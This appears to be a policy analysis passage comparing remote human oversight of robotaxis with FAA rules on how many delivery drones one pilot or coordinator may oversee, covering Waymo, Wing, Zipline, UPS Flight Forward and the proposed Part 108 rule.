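A vehicle that confidently misreads a scene does not request help from a remote operator. It might, for example, mistake a flooded street for a wet one and drive in. As Waymo expands to 15 US cities and beyond, its cars keep encountering situations that "they have no script to handle", according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). These situations are dangerous mainly when the car mistakes them for ordinary ones, since a car that recognises a situation as unfamiliar can stop somewhere sensible.

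Adding assistants would not help when a car fails to detect a problem and sends no request, because no assistant is watching the car. Such failures are a reason to improve the software or to have people watch the cars, but they don't support a cap on vehicles per assistant.

The best evidence would come from listing a company's crashes, near misses and serious traffic violations, then checking the logs to see whether the car had requested remote help before each one, and how long before. Incidents in which a rider or police officer noticed the problem before the car detected it would count against the companies. The companies already log their remote sessions, so they could do this analysis themselves and publish the result.

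A falling request rate, which Waymo offers as a sign of progress, is weaker evidence, because requests per mile fall both when the software improves and when the company raises the threshold for requesting help. Waymo's current threshold seems cautious, since its cars request help even when they could confidently proceed. A company that wanted each assistant to cover more vehicles could save staff time by raising the threshold. A higher ratio of vehicles to assistants might then make the cars less safe, even if every remaining request got a quick answer.

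Motional's one published trend has a similar problem. Unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% now. Motional credits better lane changing and obstacle avoidance, which is plausible. But these are shares of the total, so they don't show whether its cars request help less often overall, or whether they request it when they should.

Waymo told California's utilities regulator that, unless an expert reviews each stop, nobody can always be certain that a car requesting help needed it to proceed.

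### Is it safe where it stops?

Stopping is safe in a parking bay but much less safe in a traffic lane, although either can count as a minimal risk condition. The danger of waiting for an operator is roughly the risk per minute at that spot multiplied by the minutes spent waiting. The companies' claim therefore holds only where the risk per minute is close to zero, because elsewhere a slow answer adds to the danger.

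Suppose a fleet's cars stop for help 1,000 times a day, and ten of those stops are in a live traffic lane. If an assistant gets each car moving after ten seconds, the cars spend a total of 100 seconds a day stopped in traffic. If a staff shortage lengthens the wait to five minutes, the total rises to 50 minutes, 30 times as long. Those ten stops would account for most of the added danger, even though the other 990 would annoy many more people.

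Stopping can also be wrong because of what is happening around the car. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a Waymo that stood at a shooting scene in Austin while a bystander pleaded with it to go. A police officer scanned a QR code on the car to contact Waymo's specialists and got in after about 30 seconds. It took nearly another minute, with Waymo's guidance, to switch off the automated driving and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted less than three minutes, but that is a long time at a shooting.

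The officer could move the car because it had a steering wheel. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an audit the same day into how Tesla had certified the car as meeting federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). A person at the scene may be able to steer it with a touchscreen joystick, according to TechSpot's *Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals* (2026).

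ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that federal regulators are clearing the way for robotaxis without steering wheels, so such vehicles may become common. When nobody on the scene can drive a stuck car, moving it depends more on remote staff or a tow truck, and so on how many of them are available.

To test whether waiting is safe, a regulator would need a record of where vehicles stopped for help, how long they stayed, and whether they blocked an emergency crew or were hit. Cases in which help came late would be the most useful. General crash statistics can't replace them. Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers over its first 127 million fully autonomous miles. This is strong evidence that its service is safe, but assistants usually answered within seconds, so it doesn't show how the same cars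 would do if nobody answered. A company could test that on a closed course by leaving requests unanswered in a variety of places.

### Does it reject bad advice?

A vehicle can reject advice only if it has a way to check it. The specific examples in the companies' letters involve obstacles: Waymo's cyclist, and an object in the planned path that would keep a Motional car from moving. The vehicle's sensors can detect these whatever the agent suggests. Zoox makes the same point about old video, saying its car wouldn't follow guidance that "conflicts with reality".

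However, agents often supply facts that the vehicle couldn't establish for itself. If an agent says that a road is open, or that a police officer has waved the car through, the car may have little to check the answer against. In SAE International's example of the empty bag, a car that could reliably tell a bag from a lump of concrete wouldn't have asked. The car's check on the advice is therefore probably weakest on the questions where it most needs help.

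May Mobility's agents can approve driving choices that may take the vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". The company says the automated driving system must still validate each suggestion and can reject it. But when an approval is meant to lift a restriction, the vehicle can't use that restriction to catch a mistaken approval. It has to rely on its remaining checks, such as whether the path is clear.

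Waymo says it confirms with every software release that its system rejects unsafe paths, though it hasn't published the results. An outside tester could send deliberately wrong advice to the software in simulation and count how often the software followed it. The tester would need separate results for blocked paths, closed roads and misread signals, because a system could do well on the first and badly on the others. The share of advice that cars reject in ordinary service would be less useful, since a low figure could mean either good advice or weak checks.

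Markey asked the companies to describe any crash or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional reported none. Aurora replied that its specialists only advise and that the truck remains in control, which doesn't answer the question. Waymo and May Mobility treated the information as confidential, and Zoox pointed to its federal crash reports. The companies hold most of the evidence their argument depends on and have released little of it.

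If vehicles can't catch every mistake an agent makes, the agents' workload affects safety as well as waiting times. Waymo judges its agents on both correctness and handling time. An agent with requests piling up has a reason to answer quickly, and the car might not detect a mistake in a hurried answer about a closed road.

### Why the ratio matters more for monitors and remote drivers

If the companies are right on all three points, a fleet that doubled the number of cars per assistant would have longer waits and might lose riders to competitors, but its cars would be no more likely to crash. This is the strongest argument for letting the company set the ratio, and it applies only to staff who do nothing but advise.

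A person monitoring several cars must notice anything the cars have missed, so each added car lowers the chance of catching a problem, even when no car has sent a request for help.

Remote driving changes the third condition because the operator commands the steering and acceleration, whereas an adviser leaves the choice of manoeuvre to the vehicle. The software can still impose limits, as Tesla's does on speed, but its checks did not prevent the five collisions. Driving also takes more of the operator's time. If answering a question takes ten seconds and moving a stuck car takes three minutes, one recovery uses as much staff time as 18 answers. A ratio that works for Waymo's agents could therefore leave Tesla's vehicles waiting for an operator.

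Senator Markey's office argues that standards for remote staff should vary with the level of autonomy and be much stricter for a vehicle with nobody inside than for one with a safety driver. That is sensible, but it doesn't distinguish among Waymo, Aurora and Tesla, which all run vehicles with nobody inside and depend on their remote staff for different things. Separate limits for each job would account for these differences, but a company can change what its staff do without hiring anyone. Waymo's ratio would stay the same if it trained all its agents to use the 2 mph tool and allowed them to use it on city streets.

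## How US regulators let one pilot fly several delivery drones

US aviation law limits each pilot to one drone at a time by default, but the FAA grants waivers to individual companies. Since 2022, these waivers have let individual pilots fly six, ten, 50 and, in one case, 100 drones at once. Each waiver includes pages of conditions on the aircraft, the site and the crew, and the waiver for 100 drones does not cover paid deliveries beyond the pilot's sight.

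### One pilot, one drone

Part 107 is the FAA's 2016 rule for drones that weigh less than 55 pounds. Section 107.35 prohibits anyone from acting as remote pilot in command of more than one drone at the same time (eCFR, *Part 107—Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, 2016). The same limit applies to anyone handling the controls and to visual observers, who watch the drone and the surrounding sky for the pilot. A company therefore can't have one remote pilot in command supervise five people who are each flying a drone.

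The limit makes sense given the pilot's other duties. The pilot must be able to direct the drone and, throughout the flight, see it without binoculars well enough to tell which way it is heading. Either the pilot or an observer has to keep watching for other aircraft. One person could hardly do all this for two hand-flown drones in different parts of the sky. A drone that follows a programmed route requires much less of this work, which is why delivery companies ask for exceptions.

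### Waivers, exemptions and air carrier certificates

A waiver suspends named sections of Part 107 for one company's operation. Sections 107.200 and 107.205 let the FAA grant waivers, including waivers of section 107.35. To apply, a company describes its planned operation and how it will control the risks. If the FAA finds that the operation can be safe, it issues a certificate with conditions and can cancel that certificate at any time. A company that wants one pilot to fly several drones out of sight needs waivers of both section 107.35 and the line-of-sight rule.

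Delivery companies can't run their whole business under waivers. FAA waivers let Wing and Zipline, two of the largest drone delivery companies, fly drones beyond the pilot's sight, but the waivers prohibit carrying other people's property for pay on those flights.

An exemption excuses a company from rules outside Part 107, many of which assume a pilot on board. The company petitions the FAA, which publishes a summary of the petition, takes comments and decides whether the exemption is in the public interest. An exemption under section 44807 of the federal transportation code can let a drone fly without the usual airworthiness certificate.

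A Part 135 air carrier certificate allows a company to carry other people's property for pay, including beyond the pilot's sight if it also has the necessary exemptions. Seven drone companies hold one, according to the FAA's *Drone Normalization* (2026). A separate document, called operations specifications, covers the areas where each company may fly and the procedures it must follow. The FAA's *Final Programmatic Environmental Assessment* (2026) describes these specifications as the approval that "ultimately enables" flights.

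Part 107 excludes air carrier operations, so section 107.35 doesn't bind a company while it flies under Part 135. Any limit on drones per pilot has to come from that company's own exemptions, operations specifications and related documents. A Part 107 waiver for 100 drones therefore doesn't directly apply to the same company's paid service. The FAA has proposed moving paid drone deliveries to a single new rule, Part 108, but they stay under Part 135 until that rule is final and in effect.

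### From six drones to 100

Zipline's waivers show how much the permitted number of drones per pilot depends on the setting. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2022) for the company, dated 18 November, allowed one pilot to fly ten drones in daylight at a site closed to the public. At least one observer had to be present, and every drone had to stay within 0.75 nautical miles of the pilot.

Zipline's delivery operations have a lower limit. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025), dated 13 January, allows six drones per pilot and lets them pass briefly over people and moving vehicles. Each drone must carry a working parachute and fly at 150 feet or higher, with visibility of at least two miles. The line-of-sight rule still applies. A pilot may cover only one "operational volume" (a bounded block of airspace) at a time, so one pilot cannot supervise three drones in one town and three in another.

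In July, another FAA *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) again allowed ten drones per pilot, this time with flight beyond the pilot's sight at two California sites. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) of 19 November replaced it and keeps the same ratio and main conditions. The pilot must be inside the operating area, observers must watch the airspace, and only participants may enter. If an outside aircraft arrives or the drones lose their GPS signal, all flights must end as soon as is safe.

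The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025), in effect for three months from 28 May, let one Wing pilot fly 50 drones in a trial at a closed site. The drones could fly no higher than 200 feet unless Wing filed a notice to other airspace users. Before starting, the pilot had to send the drones to set points and hold them there until someone confirmed by eye that they had arrived.

On 2 September, a new FAA *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) raised Wing's limit to 100 until September 2029. It permits flight beyond the pilot's sight, brief passes over people and vehicles, and visibility as low as half a mile at ordinary sites. Wing must post enough observers to watch the airspace for two miles around each drone. The pilot must be in the continental United States, which would rule out an arrangement like Waymo's, where some agents are in the Philippines.

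According to the FAA's (2024) summary of its petition, Hylio, which makes crop-spraying drones, asked to have one pilot fly three aircraft of more than 55 pounds each, at night, within sight and without an observer. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *UAS "Advanced Operations" Exemptions* (2024) reports that the agency granted the exemption in March 2024 for any drone approved under section 44807. Hylio needed an exemption because Part 107 and its waivers do not cover drones above 55 pounds.

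The numbers in the table are based on FAA approvals or reports of them. "Pilot" means the remote pilot in command, and the drone counts are for drones operating at the same time.

| Approval | Drones per pilot | Beyond the pilot's sight? | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zipline waiver, November 2022 | 10 | No | Closed site, daylight, observer present |
| UPS Flight Forward exemption, September 2023 | 1 at first | Yes | Fixed routes; observers or ground radar |
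| Hylio exemption, March 2024 | 3 | No | Crop drones; night flight allowed without observers |
| Zipline delivery waiver, January 2025 | 6 | No | One block of airspace per pilot, parachutes |
| Wing waiver, May 2025 | 50 | Not under this waiver alone | Closed site, low altitude |
| Wing waiver, September 2025 | 100 | Yes | Observers; no paid carriage beyond sight |
| Zipline waiver, November 2025 | 10 | Yes | Two closed sites, observers; no paid carriage |

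The limits don't apply to a company's whole fleet. Wing and Zipline must each keep a separate list of every drone they use under a waiver, and that list can be longer than the limit. A drone in a hangar clearly doesn't count toward the pilot's limit of 100, but the waivers don't define when a drone starts to count, so it is unclear whether one that is powered up on its pad does. If a company has many drones waiting to launch, its total could differ considerably depending on whether they count.

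The numbers in the table reflect FAA decisions on different applications for different operations, so they aren't a record of growing human ability. Zipline had waivers for six and for ten drones per pilot in the same year, with the lower number for flights over the public. Wing's number doubled in about three months, and its pilots' attention surely did not double in that time.

### The conditions on Wing's 100 drones

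Wing's September waiver relies heavily on automation. The drones normally follow routes staff planned in advance, and a geofence, a virtual boundary in the software, keeps them inside the approved area. The pilot's screen must show each drone's position, altitude, speed, direction and battery condition, and the quality of its control link and navigation signal. The system must alert the pilot, by sound or on screen, when performance degrades, a drone crosses the geofence, the link drops or another aircraft intrudes.

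A drone that loses its link must fly a set route to try to regain it, then follow the lost-link procedure in Wing's application. Each drone also needs an independent system that can end its flight safely if the control system fails, and a failure in one drone must not interfere with the others. These conditions limit how often several drones need the pilot at once. At a ratio of one pilot to 100 drones, that probably matters more than how quickly the pilot can enter commands.

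The pilot could still have to deal with every drone at once, because flights must stop as soon as they safely can if the pilot loses two-way communication with any observer. At two seconds per command, bringing down 100 drones one by one would take more than three minutes. Wing presumably has a single command for all of them, or automation that does the same job, but the waiver doesn't specify one. It requires automatic emergency actions, such as returning, descending or holding position, and leaves the details to the application.

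The waiver requires Wing to train its pilots to follow abnormal procedures, avoid other aircraft and work as a crew, in a way "consistent with" how they will fly under the waiver. But training flights must follow the ordinary Part 107 rules, which allow one drone per pilot, so a trainee can't practise with two real drones at once, let alone 100. Wing can use simulators instead, and probably does, but the waiver doesn't require them.

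The figure of 100 drones per pilot also excludes the rest of the crew. Wing must staff each operation with the number and types of crew listed in its application, but the certificate doesn't give that number. If ten observers supported a pilot with 100 drones in the air, the operation would have about nine drones per person, which could still be very productive.

### Paid deliveries under Part 135

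The FAA's advisory committee on BVLOS flight reported in 2022, and the agency began issuing BVLOS exemptions the following year. The early exemptions mainly removed the need for observers. Zipline asked to replace observers with its detect-and-avoid system, which senses other aircraft so that the drone can keep clear of them (FAA, *Petition for Exemption; Summary of Petition Received; Zipline, Inc*, 2023). The agency agreed (Daleo, *Zipline Drone Delivery Secures Latest BVLOS Approval in Wave of FAA Exemptions*). Zipline's authorisation has 95 conditions, including a collision-avoidance plan for every location and a requirement that pilots keep the drone well clear of other aircraft (FreightWaves, *Zipline secures key operational approval for drone package deliveries*).

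The FAA wrote a shorter exemption for Wing. It found Wing's request similar in all important respects to UPS Flight Forward's and relied on the same reasoning, though it changed some conditions, according to Revolution.Aero's *Wing granted BVLOS authorisation by FAA*. Amazon Prime Air has had a Part 135 certificate since 2020. Flying's *Amazon Prime Air Secures Key FAA Drone Delivery Approval* describes remote pilots overseeing its aircraft in place of observers and relying mostly on the detect-and-avoid system. The FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact and Record of Decision* for Amazon's Florida service lists the usual combination for its current MK30 drone: a section 44807 exemption, the Part 135 certificate and operations specifications.

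The FAA does not seem to have published how many drones one pilot may fly in the paid services of Zipline, Wing or Amazon. The limits may be in documents written for each company. UPS Flight Forward, for example, told the FAA that changing its mix of pilots and observers would require amending its pilots' letters of authorisation.

Two FAA documents mention one pilot flying up to 20 delivery drones, but neither approves that ratio. The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) for the MK27-2, an earlier Amazon drone, says that operations "may include" up to 20 aircraft per pilot. The FAA (2022) used the same figure for a delivery drone from the manufacturer Wingcopter. Both documents set out the requirements a design must meet to earn a type certificate, and the figure comes from the background description of how companies might use the drone. A company would still need a separate operating approval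 before any pilot could fly 20 at once.

### Inside UPS Flight Forward's exemption

UPS Flight Forward, UPS's drone airline, wanted to move its pilots from delivery sites to an operations centre in Kentucky. From there they would fly Matternet M2 quadcopters in Florida, North Carolina and Ohio. The FAA approved the change on 6 September 2023, and its *Exemption No. 18339D* (2023) describes the evidence in unusual detail.

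UPS Flight Forward had already made more than 10,000 flights. The new element was a ground radar to replace observers, and the company tested it in stages with the defence company Raytheon. The first tests checked whether the radar could accurately detect and track other aircraft without losing them or showing many false ones. The next tests connected the radar to the pilot's display and measured timing and communication. The final tests removed a "radar observer", who had been helping to watch the radar, and checked whether the pilot's avoidance manoeuvres worked. In June, the FAA asked for more information on the risk assessment and the radar results, which UPS Flight Forward supplied in July.

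The pilot has only four commands: hold position, reverse course, resume the route and land immediately. The crew can't redraw the route. When the radar detects another aircraft, its icon on the pilot's screen is blue, turning white if the aircraft is heading for the zone where alerts begin. Inside that zone, a yellow icon and a spoken caution mean that the two aircraft are expected to stay "well clear", which UPS Flight Forward defines as 250 feet apart vertically or 2,000 feet horizontally. A red icon and a spoken warning mean that they won't stay well clear, and the pilot must manoeuvre.

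The drone flies the route by itself and can end the flight without the pilot. If it leaves its safe flight limits or crosses the geofence, it releases a parachute that has its own battery. If its main flight management computer fails and the link stays down for a set time, it flies to the nearest safety zone and lands.

UPS Flight Forward planned to start with one drone per pilot, and some of its procedures would become harder to carry out if each pilot flew more. A helicopter at 100 knots covers 2,000 feet in about 12 seconds. If it were approaching five drones and each command took four seconds, the pilot could command only three of them in that time. The red warning should come before the helicopter is that close, but the pilot would still have to choose which drone to move first. A drone that avoids traffic by itself removes most of this problem, so the detect-and-avoid systems at Zipline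 and Amazon probably matter more for raising the ratio than a better screen would.

A failure at the operations centre raises a similar difficulty. If the mission control software fails, the pilot is supposed to transfer the drone to a backup station and then reconnect or land it. A pilot flying ten drones would have to make ten transfers at the same moment, unless the backup could take them all together.

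The exemption also shows how a pilot ratio can leave out other staff. In one example from UPS Flight Forward, a route with one pilot and two observers on site would have three observers on site once the pilot moved to Kentucky. Radar reduces the number of observers, but the company still expected one pilot to work with two ground crew, who would inspect and load the drone. That is three people for one aircraft in the air, although some of them could presumably serve several flights in a shift.

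### What pilots' organisations objected to

The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a union, objected that the public couldn't judge UPS Flight Forward's petition because the company had submitted its radar test results confidentially. ALPA therefore couldn't tell whether the company had dealt properly with pilot training, collision avoidance or drones that fly off uncontrolled. The National Agricultural Aviation Association, whose members fly low over fields, also complained that it couldn't check the company's claims about the radar. The FAA replied that it had reviewed all the material, including the proprietary data, and had approved the training programme.

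That shows whether anyone checked, but outsiders still can't tell how large the safety margin is. With one drone per pilot, this may not matter much. If the company later asked to let each pilot fly ten, the most useful evidence would be how often pilots responded late or not at all when several alerts came at once, and the company might well keep that confidential.

ALPA also commented on the criteria for Amazon's MK27-2. Together with Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University and two individuals, it asked for requirements on the pilot's control station, including alerts, the handover of drones between pilots and a design that reduces the harm from long periods of low workload. Assigning fewer drones per pilot could make boredom worse, because a pilot with two reliable drones may have even less to do than a pilot with 20. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, by contrast, argued that the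 proposed list of information for the pilot was too prescriptive for highly automated aircraft.

The FAA decided that the type certificate would cover only the drone. The agency would set minimum specifications for the control station and consider the whole system when a company applied to operate. This approach is reasonable because the same drone can fly with different displays and crews, but it means a type certificate can't establish how many drones a pilot can safely manage, even when the design documents include a figure of 20.

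### What the FAA's approval promises

The FAA grants each of these waivers after finding that the company has controlled the risks of flying "in the manner you described". Wing's approved ratio applies only to the make and model in its application and to approved locations, and Wing must request an amendment if a change to its operations manual conflicts with that application. An approved ratio therefore applies only to one operator's system, which the FAA has judged safe with that many drones. The waivers don't include measurements of how well pilots notice or respond to problems, which laboratory studies examine separately.

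Wing's limit of 100 drones per pilot is therefore poor evidence against a cap of five robotaxis per assistant. Wing's drones fly planned routes inside a geofence, observers watch the sky around them, and each drone can end its own flight. A robotaxi assistant might have to deal with situations as different as a police officer's hand signals and a flooded road. Zipline's limit of six drones per pilot is also poor evidence that a pilot would fail with seven.

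The number is also a maximum, and the waivers make it hard for an outsider to tell how close a company comes to it. Wing must keep lists of its pilots and drones, training records and a maintenance log for each aircraft, but its waiver doesn't require a log of how many drones each pilot had in the air. An inspector could count the drones from the ground because they broadcast their identity and location, but would need the company's records to find out how many pilots were responsible for them.

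## The case for approving the drone system and capping the fleet

The FAA based Wing's limit of 100 drones per pilot on a review of Wing's own aircraft, routes and crew. In August 2025, the agency proposed a general rule, Part 108, that would extend this approach to most drone flights beyond visual line of sight. The proposal has no pilot role and would make the company responsible for its flights, while the FAA would accept the aircraft design, approve the flying area and regulate the software services that keep drones apart. Companies with the simpler type of authorisation could fly only a limited number of drones, but the proposal sets no general limit on drones per person.

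A regulator that examines aircraft, software, staff and procedures together can allow a higher ratio for machines that do more by themselves, instead of applying a single legal ratio to every design. A fleet cap then limits the harm if the regulator has misjudged the system.

The FAA had not finalized Part 108 by 3 December 2026. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs had been reviewing the final version since 10 July (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Congress had given the FAA until 7 December, 16 months after the agency published the proposal. The FAA had already missed the September 2024 deadline for the proposal.

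### Why the FAA would drop the pilot

The FAA's main reason is that the pilot has less and less to do. In passages of the proposal quoted by the news site DroneXL (2025), the agency argues that the industry has come to rely on "technology rather than human interaction or intervention" for safety, partly because nobody on board can take control. It concludes that a pilot's certificate doesn't suit the flights it has in mind.

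The FAA also contrasts these flights with those under Part 107. It regards most Part 107 flyers as individuals who may not know the airspace rules and fly largely by hand, so it makes them pass a knowledge test. A Part 108 operator would be an organisation with a duty to train its staff, and its aircraft would mostly fly themselves.

This is a good argument for making the company responsible. A company can rewrite a bad procedure or buy better software, which its pilots usually can't do, and it decides how many drones each employee covers. The argument is weaker against certificates, because airlines also have a duty to train their staff and the FAA still certifies their pilots and dispatchers. Better automation also means a person has to act less often, but it doesn't make the remaining cases easier. They may well be harder on average, because the software has already dealt with the simple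 ones.

### What the FAA would approve instead

Suppose a pharmacy wants to send a parcel by drone to a house three miles away. Before the flight, the drone's manufacturer would have tested the design against industry standards and declared that it complied, and the FAA would have accepted that declaration in place of a traditional airworthiness certificate. The delivery company would also need the FAA's approval for the area. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the company's application would give the area's boundaries and the approximate number of daily flights, and the company would need procedures for a lost connection.

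On the day, the company's software would describe the flight as one or more blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time. An automated data service provider, which could be an outside firm or the delivery company itself, would compare those blocks with other drones' plans. If two flights overlapped, one would have to wait or take another route. Pilot Institute, a drone training company, says software would also check during the flight whether each drone was keeping to its plan. A detect-and-avoid system would keep the drone clear of aircraft that broadcast their position.

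Each of these steps replaces something a pilot or observer would otherwise do, so the quality of the services affects how many drones one person can oversee. But if the traffic service fails, every drone that depends on it loses it at once, just when the people overseeing them have the most to do. The FAA would require companies to report such failures.

### The supervisor and the coordinator

Two jobs would replace the remote pilot in command. One, the operations supervisor, would be "the final authority as to the safe and secure operation" of all the company's drones. The company would judge whether a supervisor was qualified by training, experience or expertise. One supervisor could be responsible for the whole fleet, so a ratio of one supervisor to 100 drones would show only how many drones the company has.

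The flight coordinator would have tactical oversight of the flights, and the FAA describes coordinators as people who directly oversee aircraft and intervene if necessary. This role is closer to remote monitoring than to remote assistance, because it seems to include noticing trouble. The FAA's description is therefore somewhat at odds with its view that people will have little to do.

Coordinators would use buttons or a touchscreen to send simple commands, such as a change of speed, altitude or heading. The proposal would not allow designs that rely on a joystick or throttle. UPS Flight Forward's pilots already work much like this, with only four commands. The restriction makes higher ratios more plausible, since nobody can fly 20 drones by hand, but it also prevents a coordinator from taking manual control of a drone when its automation fails.

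Neither job would require an FAA pilot certificate or medical certificate, but both would require a Transportation Security Administration security check. Coordinators would need five hours of supervised experience on the make and model of drone within the previous 12 months. Five hours with a single drone in the air would therefore seem to qualify someone to oversee 20 of the same model, although the company would still have to judge whether that person could do it safely. Staff could work up to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, with ten hours of rest before each day's duty.

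### Who would set the number of drones per coordinator

Part 107 limits each pilot to one drone by default, but Part 108 sets no numerical limit. As the aviation lawyer Nilsson (2025) summarizes it in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, proposed section 108.210(b) would bar a company from assigning a coordinator more drones than that person can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions.

The manufacturer would apparently set the first limit. According to Pilot Institute, section 108.720 would require the manufacturer's operating instructions to give the ratio of drones to flight coordinators. DroneXL also reports that the manufacturer would decide whether a coordinator may supervise more than one drone. The FAA says it will evaluate proposals to fly multiple drones case by case.

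These accounts are compatible if the manufacturer sets a maximum for each model, the company staffs at or below it, and the FAA reviews the result. A manual might then allow 30 drones per coordinator, while a company with new staff or a difficult site would have to assign fewer. Nilsson adds that FAA-approved standards would govern the assessment. Those standards will probably matter more than the rule's wording, because the word "safely" could allow almost any ratio until someone defines a test for it.

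The emergency clause may be the strictest part. Suppose a coordinator needs 15 seconds to send one drone to a landing site, and each drone can hold its position for two minutes. The coordinator can then handle eight drones if an emergency affects all of them, or 80 if the company assumes that no emergency will affect more than one drone in ten. The permitted ratio would therefore depend mainly on that assumption. A command that lands all the drones at once would raise the ratio further.

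It is less clear whether every operation would need a coordinator. Section 108.310 covers who may do the job, and Nilsson summarises it as allowing only people the company has qualified and authorised to direct flights. The FAA's fact sheet lists the supervisor and the coordinator as positions it would require, under a heading about certified operators. DroneXL, however, reads the proposal as requiring a coordinator only when the manufacturer's instructions do. On that reading, a drone whose accepted instructions didn't call for a coordinator could fly with nobody monitoring it, and its fleet would have no operator ratio.

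The manufacturer's role also creates a conflict of interest. Wing and Zipline design the drones they fly, so they would write the maximum ratio into the manual and also save on wages by raising it. A firm that sells drones to others has a similar incentive because a high ratio makes its drones cheaper to run, though an accident would hurt its sales. The FAA's review would be the main outside check on both kinds of company. The waiver certificates that state Wing's and Zipline's ratios are public, but a manufacturer's manual may be available only to its customers and the FAA.

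### What a fleet cap limits

The proposal has two types of authorisation. One of them, a permit, would cover lower-risk flights and limit the number of drones to 100 for package delivery and 25 for aerial surveying or civic work such as disaster response. For agriculture, DRONELIFE (2025) gives a limit of 25, while Nilsson and Pilot Institute give 10.

A company that wants a larger fleet would need an operating certificate. That involves a safety management system, a training programme and validation tests, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Package delivery over denser areas, meaning those within roughly half a mile of a group of 100 or more people, would also need a certificate, whatever the size of the fleet. The FAA's *Drone Integration Concept of Operations* (2025) sets out the principle behind this, a "safety continuum" in which oversight increases with the risk to the public.

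As with robotaxis, the effect of the cap depends on which machines count. DRONELIFE describes it as a limit on drones operating at the same time, DroneXL describes it as a limit on registered drones in the fleet, and Nilsson refers to "active" aircraft in one of the categories. A company with 100 drones in the air and 60 on chargers would comply under DRONELIFE's description but exceed the limit under DroneXL's.

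A fleet cap and an operator ratio limit different things. A hypothetical delivery company that keeps 100 drones in the air for ten hours a day flies 1,000 hours daily. If one forced landing happens for every 10,000 flight hours, however many people are watching, the company would average one every ten days. The table compares it with a company five times as large, which would need a certificate. The last column divides each coordinator's time equally among the drones.

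| Drones in the air | Coordinators on duty | Drones per coordinator | Average days between forced landings | Attention per drone per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 10 | 36 seconds |
| 100 | 20 | 5 | 10 | 12 minutes |
| 500 | 5 | 100 | 2 | 36 seconds |
| 500 | 100 | 5 | 2 | 12 minutes |

With a cap of 100 drones, the company can't have forced landings as often as the larger one, but it can still choose between 36 seconds and 12 minutes of attention for each drone. With a cap of five drones per coordinator, each drone gets 12 minutes, but the fleet can grow as long as the company keeps hiring coordinators. If coordinators prevent some forced landings, the ratio will also affect how often they happen. The size of this effect is an empirical question, and the FAA assumes in its case for Part 108 that it is small.

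Even as a limit on exposure, the cap is loose. A company with 100 drones could fly them for four hours a day or for 20 under the same cap. The approximate number of daily flights in each area approval measures exposure more directly. The cap also applies to each company separately, so five permit holders could put 500 drones over one town. The District of Columbia's robotaxi bill avoids this problem by also capping all companies' combined fleet.

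Pilot Institute notes that certificates often remove the limit on the number of aircraft. The companies with the most drones, and probably the most drones per coordinator, would therefore often have no fixed cap and depend on the FAA's review alone. For them, closer scrutiny begins at 100 aircraft.

Closer scrutiny at that point still makes sense. A software fault in a fleet of 20 affects at most 20 drones, and a regulator can learn from it before the same software runs on 2,000. Fleet size is also easier to check than staffing, since the company must report its drones' registrations.

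Part 108 would also make ratios easier to check. Companies would have to record the date, time and duration of every flight and the names of the staff assigned to it. If one coordinator's name appears on 14 flights in the air at 10:05, the ratio at that moment was at least one to 14. Wing's current waiver requires no such log. But the FAA doesn't list the ratio among the items companies would report to it, so an inspector would have to ask for the records and calculate it.

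### Objections to coordinators without certificates

The official record of the FAA's (2025) proposal lists 1,025,014 public comments. *Part 108* (Huber, 2025), an article in a helicopter industry magazine, put the total at nearly 3,100, so most of the million were presumably copies of mass letters. The FAA normally answers comments when it publishes a final rule, so until then its reply to critics is the reasoning in the proposal.

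Pilot Institute, which sells training for drone pilots and so has a commercial interest in certificates, made the most pointed objection on staffing. According to DroneXL (2025), the company compared coordinators in its comment with airline dispatchers, who need an FAA certificate and 200 hours of training at an approved facility. It warned that without a common test, companies could create minimal courses and train staff poorly. It asked the FAA to require a Part 107 remote pilot certificate and an additional rating for autonomous BVLOS flights.

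The comparison with dispatchers is apt, because they also oversee several flights without touching the controls. It undermines the FAA's suggestion that a job with no hand-flying needs no certificate. Requiring a Part 107 certificate is a less convincing remedy. The FAA describes it as requiring a knowledge test but no test of skill, so it wouldn't show whether someone could handle three alerts among 20 drones. A practical test in a simulator, at the company's intended ratio of drones to operators, would be more relevant than either the Part 107 exam or five hours of supervised flying.

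DroneUp, a drone company, also "unequivocally opposes" removing the remote pilot and calls the coordinator's title ambiguous. Its opposition deserves some weight because DroneUp could save money by hiring people without certificates. But the requirement would hurt a company that already employs certificated pilots less than it would hurt a new competitor.

Some commenters disliked that coordinators could give only high-level commands and couldn't fly a drone manually, according to DLA Piper's (2025) later summary of the docket. The FAA answers that the aircraft itself must remain stable and under control in abnormal conditions. This division of labour is reasonable if the aircraft meets that requirement, especially since a coordinator flying one drone manually could do little for the other 19.

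The FAA's answer therefore depends on the manufacturer's declaration. Autonomy Global's *The Fine Print of Part 108* objects that these declarations lack a clear independent check. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from the industry association AUVSI, instead supports tiered oversight and self-declared compliance with industry standards, arguing that the existing patchwork of waivers has held back growth.

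Self-declaration is easier to defend for the airframe than for the ratio. Another laboratory can repeat a test of a wing or a battery and should get the same result. A claim that one coordinator can manage 30 drones depends on the people in the trial, the alerts they faced and how tired they were. A manufacturer could choose experienced staff and run the trial at a quiet time. If the FAA accepts declared ratios, its standards should at least specify the trial's staffing, alerts and operator fatigue.

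### Aircraft that a coordinator cannot see

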